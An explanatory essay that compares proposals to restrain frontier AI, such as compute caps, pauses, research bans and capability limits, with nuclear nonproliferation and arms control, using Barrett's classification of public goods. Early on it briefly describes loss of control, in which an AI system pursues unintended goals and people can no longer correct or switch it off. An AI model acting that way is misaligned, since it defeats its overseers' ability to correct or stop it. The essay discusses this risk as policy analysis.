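# AI Risk Reduction as Mutual Restraint, Compared with Nuclear Nonproliferation

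## Public goods supplied by refraining, and the nuclear treaty as the standard example

A public good is something whose benefits reach everyone, including those who did nothing to supply it. Most public goods, such as lighthouses and vaccines, take effort to produce, but others are supplied when people refrain from doing something. The economist Scott Barrett calls these mutual-restraint goods. His leading examples include nuclear nonproliferation, which most of the world's states supply by keeping their promise under a 1968 treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. Proposals to limit or slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would require similar restraint from governments and companies, each of which might gain by going ahead.

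### Why states undersupply public goods

Whiteside (2009), in a review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, uses a lighthouse to explain the two properties that define a public good. The light is nonrival, because one ship's use of it leaves just as much for the next, and nonexcludable, because the keeper cannot hide it from ships whose owners have not paid. Every shipowner therefore does best by free riding, or letting somebody else pay, and if they all reason this way, nobody builds the lighthouse. The same logic holds at any scale. Chin (2021), in *What Are Global Public Goods?*, gives fireworks as a local public good and national defence as a national one.

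Within a country, the government can compel people to contribute to a public good. It taxes them to pay for the army, sometimes conscripts them, and prosecutes those who evade either duty. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) starts from the fact that no institution can compel states in this way, so a state joins a treaty only if it chooses to. An international agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must prefer staying to leaving, given how the others will respond.

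Barrett considers the simplest case, a good that either exists or does not. B₁ is the largest benefit any one country would get from the good, and C is the cost of supplying it. If B₁ is greater than C, somebody will probably supply the good, and the country with the most to gain may well pay for all of it. Barrett's example is the polio vaccine, with the United States as that country. If C is greater than B₁ but less than the total benefit to all countries, every country would be better off with the good, but none will pay for it alone. Barrett thinks countries will often still supply it, but they have to coordinate their contributions.

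When cooperation depends on a threat, the threat has to meet two conditions that are hard to meet together. It must be severe enough that countries do not gain by cheating, and credible, meaning that the countries carrying it out are better off doing so than doing nothing. Two countries can often manage both. If the United States and Canada agree to clean up the Great Lakes and one of them goes back to polluting, the other has no reason to keep paying for clean water it will not get. The threat is weaker when there are many members, because those who withdraw their cooperation to punish one defector also hurt themselves and each other. For example, after the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the other parties went ahead without it.

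### Barrett's five types

Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods by what their supply depends on. *Global Public Goods* (Buchholz and Sandler, 2021), a survey of the economic literature, calls this feature the "aggregator technology" and treats it as one of four defining properties, along with nonrivalry, nonexcludability and how far the benefits spread. AI Impacts, a project that studies the long-term effects of AI, reprinted Barrett's full classification in 2016. The table below condenses it.

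| Type | Supply depends on | Example | Does somebody have to pay? | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one state or group | Defence against asteroids | Yes, when states supply it together | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Eradicating a disease | In some cases | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all states | Slowing climate change | Yes, with rich countries helping poorer ones | Yes |
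| Mutual restraint | States not doing something | Nuclear nonproliferation | No | Yes |
| Coordination | States doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No | No, once enough states take part |

The types apply to particular tasks, so a single subject can include several of them. Barrett lists nonproliferation, the non-use of nuclear weapons and bans on nuclear testing under mutual restraint, but puts securing nuclear materials under weakest link, because a thief needs only one badly guarded store.

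Barrett gives his chapters on mutual restraint and coordination paired titles, one about agreeing what states ought not to do and the other about agreeing what they ought to do. The two problems differ in who gains from deviating. A country that kept its own measure of time would mostly inconvenience itself, whereas a country that builds a bomb while its neighbours refrain gains something. Suppose there are N states, and arming benefits a state by g but harms every other state by h. Each state is then better off by g if it arms, whatever the others do. If they all arm, each ends up with g − (N − 1)h, which is worse than if none had armed whenever (N − 1)h is larger than g. With ten states, g = 3 and h = 1, each state ends up at −6 instead of 0.

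That sketch is too pessimistic about some states, because g is not fixed. A government has less use for a bomb if its rival has none, so it may need assurance more than deterrence, and may be willing to refrain if it can be sure its rival will too. Anomaly (2009), in another review of *Why Cooperate?*, distinguishes the free-rider problem from the assurance problem and credits the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, with solving both. Its members imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out, but only once a quorum had signed, so early signatories knew they would not bear the burden alone.

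According to Barrett, mutual restraint requires states to agree on what they will not do, and such an agreement is hard to enforce but needs no financing. He lists treaties, norms and customary law as the available instruments. Customary law consists of rules that bind states because states consistently follow them as a matter of legal duty.

Norms can secure a surprising amount of restraint. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though, according to AI Impacts' account of Barrett's book, nuclear powers have fought non-nuclear opponents against whom the weapon would have given them a military advantage. But the whole world would know within hours if a state broke the taboo on use, while a government can work on a bomb in secret for years. A norm against building weapons therefore needs inspectors, which is one reason to have a treaty that provides for them.

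Only the financing entry, which treats restraint as free, is doubtful. A state saves a good deal of money by not building a bomb, but it also gives something up and may ask for compensation. The nuclear treaty contains promises to the states that gave up the option of a bomb, and these look a lot like compensation. Determining whether restraint is free requires checking the record of what states asked for and received.

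Anomaly has a different objection, that Barrett goes too far in extending the idea of a public good to bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement. The framework is useful because it identifies results that everybody can recognise as beneficial whatever their moral views, and it is unclear how many people have an informed opinion about cloning. The same point applies to a ban on any technology with large peaceful uses. A government that does not believe the technology is dangerous will see the ban only as a loss, and no scheme of mutual restraint will appeal to it until that belief changes.

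### The bargain in the nuclear treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, a page of the United Nations disarmament office, gives the full text of its eleven articles. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

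Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or seek help in making them. The five weapon states keep theirs, but under Article I they undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state get them. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties agree to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for it. Article VI adds a promise by all parties, including the five weapon states, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

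The promise in Article II is firmer than the one in Article VI. Article II is a flat prohibition that takes effect when a state joins, and inspectors check compliance, whereas Article VI has no deadline, numerical targets or inspectors. The restraint is therefore mutual among the non-nuclear-weapon states, but much less so between them and the five nuclear-weapon states. The majority cannot easily change the terms, because an amendment needs the votes of all five. A dissatisfied member can withdraw under Article X on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

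The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is not a party to the treaty. Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the agency and accept its safeguards, the accounting and inspections used to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA counted 182 non-nuclear-weapon states with such agreements in force in May 2023 and four without. Article III does not place this duty on the five nuclear-weapon states.

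The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) puts the treaty's membership at 191 states. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* counts 190, or 191 with North Korea, which announced in January 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993, before suspending its first withdrawal, and there is still no definitive legal opinion on whether it is a member. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. To join, the first three would have to dismantle their weapons and open their nuclear materials to inspection. South Africa joined this way in 1991.

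Nine states now have nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises five of them as nuclear powers, and the others are India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined it, and North Korea. Together the nine held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its yearbook. Of the last four, only North Korea is a plain case of defection, which means doing openly or in secret what an agreement forbids. The number nine is often read as a success for the treaty, and it may be one, but a count of states cannot separate those the treaty held back from those that never wanted a bomb. It does show that nonproliferation comes in degrees. Each new nuclear power makes the world more dangerous, but the restraint of the remaining states still has value, and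 the treaty has survived several such additions.

The bargain is nevertheless under strain on both sides. Members review the treaty about every five years, and in May 2026 they failed for the third consecutive time to agree on a closing document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that a main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's safeguarded nuclear facilities. The five weapon states, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, called the outcome a blow to the "grand bargain" in which other states forgo weapons if the weapon states move towards disarmament. By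 November, members of Iran's parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

### What AI restraint would restrain

Companies build a modern AI model by training it. They start with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They then run text and other data through the model repeatedly, changing the parameters slightly each time to improve its output. The whole process is called a training run. The chips and processing it uses are called compute, which developers also need to run the finished model for users.

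A training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, each of which is called a FLOP. Training a standard language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token of training data, where a token is a word or part of a word. About two of the six compute the model's output, and the other four compute how to adjust the parameters. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

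The largest models need so many chips because training them takes computation on this scale. A single specialised AI chip that sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice would need about 5,700 years to complete this run. To finish in 100 days, the developer would need roughly 21,000 such chips in constant communication, along with the buildings, power and cooling to run them. The chips are scarce because few firms can make them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

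Advocates of restraint want to prevent three main harms. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. The second is catastrophic misuse, such as a group using a model to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. The third is conflict between great powers. AI Impacts argued in 2016 that other countries would see any state building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as a serious security threat. Fear of that state's advantage could start a race in which countries put speed before safety, which would also make loss of control more likely.

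Proposals for restraint take several forms. A compute cap bans training runs above a stated number of FLOP, such as 10²⁶. A pause is an agreed halt to advancing AI capabilities, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. A capability limit forbids developers to build or release systems that can do specified dangerous things, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, however little compute went into those systems.

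## Deciding which AI risks call for mutual restraint and which nuclear agreement to compare

Work on AI safety includes many tasks, and only some of them require anybody to refrain from anything. Agreements are slow to negotiate and hard to enforce, so it makes sense to check first whether a given risk needs one. Three questions do most of the sorting:

1. Can one party undo the good for everybody else?
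2. Would that party lose a private benefit by holding back, even if everybody else held back too?
3. How many parties are able to act?

If no single party can undo a public good, its supply depends on effort or coordination. If one party can undo it but gains nothing by doing so, it is a weakest-link good. If one party can undo it and gains by doing so, it depends on mutual restraint, and the number of parties capable of undoing it determines who has to sign an agreement. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper on coordination failures, uses a longer test that also includes whether everyone is worse off when everyone defects and whether anyone can enforce a promise.

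### Sorting the tasks

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Only one laboratory needs to find a method, so the research is a single best effort, like the polio vaccine. But a country that obtains a vaccine wants to use it, whereas a developer in a race may leave a safety method unused if it makes the model slower or weaker. Getting everybody to use the method is a separate problem. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, add that safety research often improves capabilities as well. For example, research into what happens inside a model can help people both supervise it and build a stronger one. A government may therefore keep the results from its rivals, so that only its own country benefits.

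Securing model weights is a weakest-link task. The weights are the parameters of a trained model, and anybody with a copy can run the model without having to train it. If five companies hold models that could help design a pathogen and four guard the weights well, a thief will target the fifth. That company gains nothing from the theft, but it may spend too little on security because much of the harm would fall on outsiders. Minimum standards and some technical help could fix that.

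Publishing the weights gives them to the same people, but the company does it on purpose and gains users and influence. Keeping dangerous weights unpublished therefore requires mutual restraint.

Halting frontier training, the training of the most capable models, also calls for mutual restraint, because a developer that carries on can build the system the others stopped in order to avoid. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe what a company can gain by being first. It can patent its innovations or keep them secret, make it hard for users to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its competitors do. Few parties can train frontier models, since the largest runs need tens of thousands of chips.

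| Task | Can one party undo it? | Does that party gain by it? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | No | Does not arise | Single best effort |
| Guarding weights against theft | Yes, by guarding them badly | No, apart from savings on security | Weakest link |
| Keeping dangerous weights unpublished | Yes, by publishing | Yes, in users and influence | Mutual restraint |
| Halting frontier training | Yes, by continuing | Yes, in market share or power | Mutual restraint |
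| Applying strict safety rules in every country | Yes, by offering laxer ones | Yes, by attracting developers | Mutual restraint |

The last row differs from the classification by Blomquist and colleagues, who treat safety standards as an aggregate effort. They also warn that developers may move to countries with lighter rules. A country that attracts developers this way gains by undercutting the others, which is characteristic of a mutual-restraint problem.

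### Why a weakest link needs a different remedy

Weakest-link and mutual-restraint goods are easy to confuse because in both, a single party can spoil the outcome for everyone. One can tell them apart by imagining that every party but one has complied and asking what the last one wants to do.

Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods illustrates this with smallpox. Eradicating the disease cost about $100 million more than controlling it, spread over roughly ten years, and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one had a strong reason to eliminate it too, because it could then stop vaccinating for good. Some poor countries could not afford to eliminate it, so they needed money and help, but nobody had to threaten them. Barrett contrasts this with the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Each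 country may prefer to keep using some of these chemicals while all the others ban them, so the agreement needs enforcement.

Frontier training is closer to the ozone case. A developer has the most to gain from continuing when every other developer has stopped, because it then has the market to itself and possibly much more.

Blomquist and colleagues classify unsafe AI development anywhere in the world as a weakest-link problem, and recommend basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction. This is sensible for a country that lacks trained inspectors, but it would do little about a well-equipped laboratory that knows the risks and goes ahead because it expects to win. Elsewhere in their report they describe a prisoner's dilemma between rival states, but mutual restraint is not one of their three classes of problem.

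### What AI Impacts classed as mutual restraint

Wulfsohn's *Friendly AI as a global public good* (2016), written for AI Impacts, appears to be the first application of Barrett's scheme to AI. By "friendly AI" he meant superintelligence that is safe and benefits humanity as a whole. He classed as mutual restraint the need for leaders to avoid a race and to refrain from capturing the benefits for their own country or political allies, whether by building in values that favoured them or by controlling the system directly. He classed the technical problems of controlling a superintelligence and giving it good values as a single best effort, but only "in isolation", because he expected a serious attempt at them only if there were no race.

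Wulfsohn assumed that governments would lead development, but companies do. Governments can still restrain development by binding their own companies by law. An international agreement needs to include the states where the leading developers work, and there may be very few of those. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite a 2023 article in which Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison treat China as the only AI superpower besides the United States.

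A more serious weakness of the promise not to capture the benefits is that it stops being mutual once one country controls a superintelligence. The others may then have nothing left to withhold from that country, which can keep or break its promise as it likes. An agreement against capture therefore has to restrain an earlier step, such as the training run, while the other parties can still respond.

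### Whether one breach ends the good

Barrett's chapter calls a good binary if it is all-or-nothing, and continuous if it can exist in larger or smaller amounts. Nonproliferation is continuous, because a tenth nuclear state would weaken it without ending it. AI restraint may be binary when the risk is loss of control, because one uncontrolled superintelligence could end the benefits of restraint for everyone, including those who kept their commitments.

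Whether a good is all-or-nothing or continuous makes a large difference when many parties could defect. Suppose each of N parties independently defects with probability p. An all-or-nothing good, which a single defection ends, survives with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 1% and 182 parties, roughly the number of non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT, this is only about 16%. If the good is continuous, the same figures mean about two new nuclear states and 180 that still refrain, which is unwelcome but bearable. With only five parties, an all-or-nothing good has about a 95% chance of surviving, so an agreement to protect one depends heavily on keeping the number of capable parties small.

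Most breaches would not be catastrophic. A run slightly over a compute cap would probably produce a slightly better model, and the risks of misuse and war also rise gradually. But nobody knows how far a developer can go before a system escapes control, so the parties may learn too late that a breach was catastrophic.

Barrett thinks binary goods are usually easier to supply than continuous ones, and there is a version of this argument for AI, in which a party that ends the good also loses it. Dasdan applies this to loss of control, which would harm the winner of a race as well as the losers, so even a likely winner should prefer joint restraint. He concedes that the argument weakens if developers discount the risk or believe they can control what they build. This seems to me the crux, since a government that trusts its own engineers more than anyone else's may see the same training run as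 a risk worth taking.

### When a large lead makes an agreement unnecessary

A party that is far enough ahead can slow down without asking anyone else to. Askell and colleagues note that the further the leading company is ahead of the second, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. If the leader needs four extra months to make its next model safe, a 12-month lead lets it take that time and still be eight months ahead, but with a three-month lead it would end up a month behind.

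This protects the leader's position but makes only the leader's model safe. The followers still reach the same capability some months later. Unilateral restraint provides the public good only if the followers are by then willing to use the leader's safety methods, or if the leader can stop them. Otherwise, it only delays the risk. If the aim is a lasting halt, no lead is long enough, because the followers will eventually overtake the leader.

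Leads are also hard to measure and keep. Dasdan points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 reached frontier-level reasoning with much more efficient training than its rivals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Toby Ord draws a similar lesson from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American atomic bomb programme. Soviet spies got through its security, and Ord expects that key ideas in AI would leak at a similar rate, leaving a leader little time for safety work. A lead also does not guarantee restraint. Fujimoto and Benz recount that the United States had a clear nuclear advantage in the 1940s and 1950s and enlarged its stockpile to preserve it.

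### Three nuclear precedents

If a risk does call for mutual restraint, the next step is to choose the right nuclear agreement to compare it with. The three main candidates restrain different parties from different things.

The NPT is mainly an agreement by many states not to acquire nuclear weapons. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, observes that giving up these weapons is a sacrifice for every state, because nobody can predict the security environment decades ahead. Even so, far more states have given up the option than have kept it.

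Arms control limits the weapons of rivals who are already armed. The United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile launchers under SALT I in 1972, abolished a class of land-based missiles under the INF Treaty in 1987 and cut their long-range arsenals under START in 1991. Fujimoto and Benz trace such treaties to a stage of the Cold War when neither side could win a nuclear war but both kept looking for an advantage by putting more warheads on each missile and improving their defences. The treaties limited the weapons that made the standoff less stable. According to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, they were usually narrow but had robust verification, and the other nuclear powers could stay out of them because their forces were small. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026.

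The third precedent is non-use, a taboo under which states keep their nuclear weapons but do not fire them. Wulfsohn took it as his model for AI and suggested that a treaty between the countries able to build superintelligence could help create a similar taboo.

An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI would most resemble arms control, because both countries already have advanced AI, both would accept the same kind of limit, and each could respond to a breach by resuming its own work. The NPT is a poor model for such an agreement because neither country would agree to give up something the other could keep. The NPT does fit efforts to stop dangerous AI from spreading to other countries, which involve many states, most of them far behind the frontier, and a few suppliers who control what those states would need.

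Agreements not to use nuclear weapons are a good comparison for promises not to use AI in particular ways, such as to disable another country's nuclear forces, but a poor one for loss of control. A government can own a bomb for decades without firing it, whereas an AI system that nobody can control might do harm without anyone deciding to use it, so the dangerous act is building it.

Mixing the precedents leads to bad inferences. The NPT's long membership list includes states that never wanted a bomb, so it is weak evidence about how two rivals at the frontier would behave. The Soviet-American treaties are better evidence, but they left each side able to destroy the other. They are much stronger evidence that rivals will accept a cap than that they will stop altogether.

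Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that a multilateral AI agreement will follow until the major powers have a similar understanding of what stability in AI would mean. If they are right, a wide agreement on the spread of AI probably has to wait for a narrower one between the major powers.

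The nuclear agreements differ, but they affect one another. According to the Quincy Institute, China's growing arsenal has made it harder for Washington and Moscow to agree on limits, and a race among the three puts pressure on states without nuclear weapons to seek their own. Russia, which has relied on Iranian and North Korean arms in its war in Ukraine, now resists pressure on both countries' nuclear programmes. The United States and China would likewise find it harder to agree on AI limits as soon as a third country came close to the frontier.

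### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Some critics think the whole comparison is a mistake. Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, discusses their argument in a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and checked the reference lists of the works she selected. She excluded works that did not engage properly with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or only proposed extending existing law to military uses of AI.

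The works cover four problem areas. Some are about the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists tried to control a weapon that did not yet exist. Others deal with international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, or domestic safety regulation. Those on safety regulation draw mainly on nuclear power stations, and are more about making a technology safe than persuading anyone to give it up.

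The critics Hatz cites make four main objections:

- A nuclear weapon is a narrow military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. For this reason most scholars in her review reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole.
- Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the bomb.
- Software is intangible and easy to copy, and so harder to monitor than uranium. Publishing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.
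- Countries do not share a view of the danger comparable to the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

Hatz accepts these differences but replies that the analogy has three uses that do not require the technologies to be alike. It provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing strategic competition. It also provides warnings, and differences can help here because people can learn from finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Finally, it widens the range of policies people are prepared to discuss, because serious officials once considered putting all dangerous nuclear activity under international control.

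The reply answers anyone who wants to drop the comparison entirely. It is less useful to someone who wants to copy a nuclear institution, because copying requires the two cases to be alike in the ways that made the institution work. Her selection of 43 also somewhat favours her conclusion, because it would leave out a critic who rejected the analogy without drawing recommendations from a nuclear case.

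The objections also differ in strength. AI's general usefulness makes it harder to give up, but nuclear technology has peaceful uses too, and the NPT was written to accommodate them. Private ownership changes whom a government must regulate at home. Being intangible makes finished models much harder to control, but this is a smaller problem for frontier training, which needs large buildings full of chips. Fujimoto and Benz repeat several of these objections and still use the nuclear comparison, partly because no other field has such a long record of hostile powers reaching agreements they could verify.

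The lack of a shared view of the danger is the most damaging objection to a mutual-restraint agreement in particular, for the reason Anomaly gave in the case of cloning. It is also the objection most open to change because, although software will remain easy to copy, governments can revise their opinion of a risk, as they did after 1945.

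## Choosing what to limit: compute, time, research or capability

Governments that agree to restrain frontier AI still have to specify what they will limit. Nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous, so a treaty has to forbid something measurable that comes before that point. Drafters have proposed limiting compute, time, research or capability, and each option leaves a different gap.

| Limit | What it forbids | What stays allowed | What counts as a breach | How it fails |
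|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Training runs above a set number of FLOP | Smaller runs, and using existing models | A run over the number | Better methods get more out of the same FLOP |
| Research ban | Work on better training methods and chips | Applied research, for example in medicine | Doing, funding or publishing banned work | The boundary is vague, and ideas are easy to hide |
| Pause | Advancing past an agreed level for a time | Using and studying existing systems | Advancing before the pause ends | It ends too early, or the parties cannot agree that it should end |
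| Capability ceiling | Models that score beyond a set level | Anything short of that level | A model that passes it | Developers improve what the score misses |

### Compute caps

In *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil made an early proposal for a worldwide ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. Their treaty would also include supporting duties, such as testing emergency plans, protecting whistleblowers and negotiating an agency to enforce it.

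The most detailed draft since then comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They use compute as a stand-in because a developer knows roughly how many FLOP a training run will take.

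Article I of the draft forbids each party to develop superintelligence by any means or to engage in activities that "materially advance" towards it. Articles II and IV put these prohibitions in numerical terms.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports the code, data and expected FLOP in advance, uses only techniques on an approved list, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
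| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an already trained model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The cap is low enough that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. The 500-billion-parameter run described earlier takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 90 times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because a cap that is too strict rules out some useful products, whereas one that is too loose might allow the system the treaty is meant to prevent. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits below the fleets of the day and made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

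The proposed agreement would let people keep and run old models, and nobody could recall weights that a company had already published. It would therefore set a separate limit on further training, to stop developers from substantially improving powerful old models.

Article V would require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, to sit in a declared facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues matched this threshold to the caps on training. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could evade the reporting rule. Breaking the main cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would take them about two years.

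The draft would also let the coalition's technical body permit larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoed the decision. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, required two-thirds of a 15-member council to approve each exemption. A treaty probably needs some exemptions, because governments will not easily give up better medicine. But a medical model trained on most of the world's scientific literature might also be a capable general model, and every exemption would invite a similar objection.

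The definition of a training run covers any process that optimises a model's parameters, but it does not clearly cover the compute an existing model uses to write training data for a new one. A developer could shift much of the work to generating data and so keep the official compute total down. Inspectors could object if the technique was not on the approved list, so for runs above 10²² FLOP the list matters almost as much as the compute limit.

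*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a conditional treaty with a less strict threshold. A developer could exceed it but would have to accept audits of its model, information security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes could order the developer to stop if the risk was unacceptable. The developer would breach the treaty by evading the audit or ignoring the order, regardless of the size of its training run.

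A conditional treaty is easier to sign because it does not require leading companies to stop at once. It also depends much more on the auditors, who would need tests that reveal danger in time and enough authority to halt a project on which a company had already spent billions. Scher and colleagues do not believe that anyone, including regulators, yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, so they reserve this kind of oversight for training runs below their cap.

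### How better methods wear down a fixed cap

A FLOP limit stays the same while developers learn to do more with each FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a cap of C FLOP lets developers build what would have taken C × gᵗ FLOP when the cap was set.

Scher and colleagues use g = 3, from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. The table applies that rate to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and adds a faster rate for comparison.

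| Years after the cap takes effect | Equivalent at the start, if g = 3 | Equivalent at the start, if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁹ |

If the dangerous level is 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods available at the start, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP leaves a hundredfold safety margin. That margin is gone in ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years, if methods become three times as efficient each year, and in two years if they become ten times as efficient each year.

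The threefold figure is a historical average, and recent progress has probably been faster. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them far less. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would not have stopped any of these training runs. They included runs for models that advanced the frontier, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains.

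McCandlish added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. This matters for anyone setting a compute cap. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates software progress by using data on training compute to work out how much of the improvement in capabilities came from more compute and how much from better software. If outsiders overestimate the compute used to train the newest models, they will credit too much of the improvement to compute and too little to software, and so expect a cap to stay effective for longer than it would.

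Epoch AI also estimated, in September 2026, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. This figure tracks what users pay for answers of a given quality, which falls when chips become cheaper or companies serve models more efficiently. A company can also lower the price by training a small, cheap model on the answers of a large one, but this does not reduce the compute that went into the large one. The figure therefore should not replace g in the formula, where using 13 would wrongly imply that the hundredfold margin disappears in 1.8 years.

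The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the cap, and Scher and colleagues allow for this. The technical body's director could tighten a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could therefore restore the looser limit by withholding approval. The earlier draft required only a majority of its council, which would make tightening easier, but the two countries would have to accept that they could be outvoted on a matter of national security.

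Lowering the cap also has a practical limit. If methods improve threefold a year, the largest safe undeclared cluster shrinks from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to start monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anybody could do and think would be wrong to try.

### Restricting research

A treaty can slow the erosion by restricting the research that causes it. If a research ban cut the yearly gain from threefold to about 1.7-fold, the hundredfold margin would last more than eight years instead of four.

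Scher and colleagues give two reasons for a ban besides this steady erosion. First, progress sometimes comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold. A jump like that could make a cap too high before anyone had time to lower it. Second, a quite different approach to AI might need so little compute that no realistic cap would cover it.

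Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of work:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI;
- methods for training across scattered sites or otherwise evading the caps;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- more powerful or efficient chip designs.

The technical body would classify each restricted activity as either banned or controlled, meaning that it could continue under monitoring. Parties could not conduct, fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

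Governments and scientists have restricted knowledge before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California voluntarily ruled out certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Both fields were younger and smaller than machine learning is now. Thousands of people already know how to improve AI models, and many of the methods are in published papers.

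The boundary between safety and capabilities research is also hard to draw because, as Blomquist and colleagues noted, safety research often improves capabilities. A strict ban might block some of the work that would eventually let the parties lift it, but developers might get around a lenient one by relabeling capabilities research as safety research. The draft leaves these decisions to officials, who would be making them constantly.

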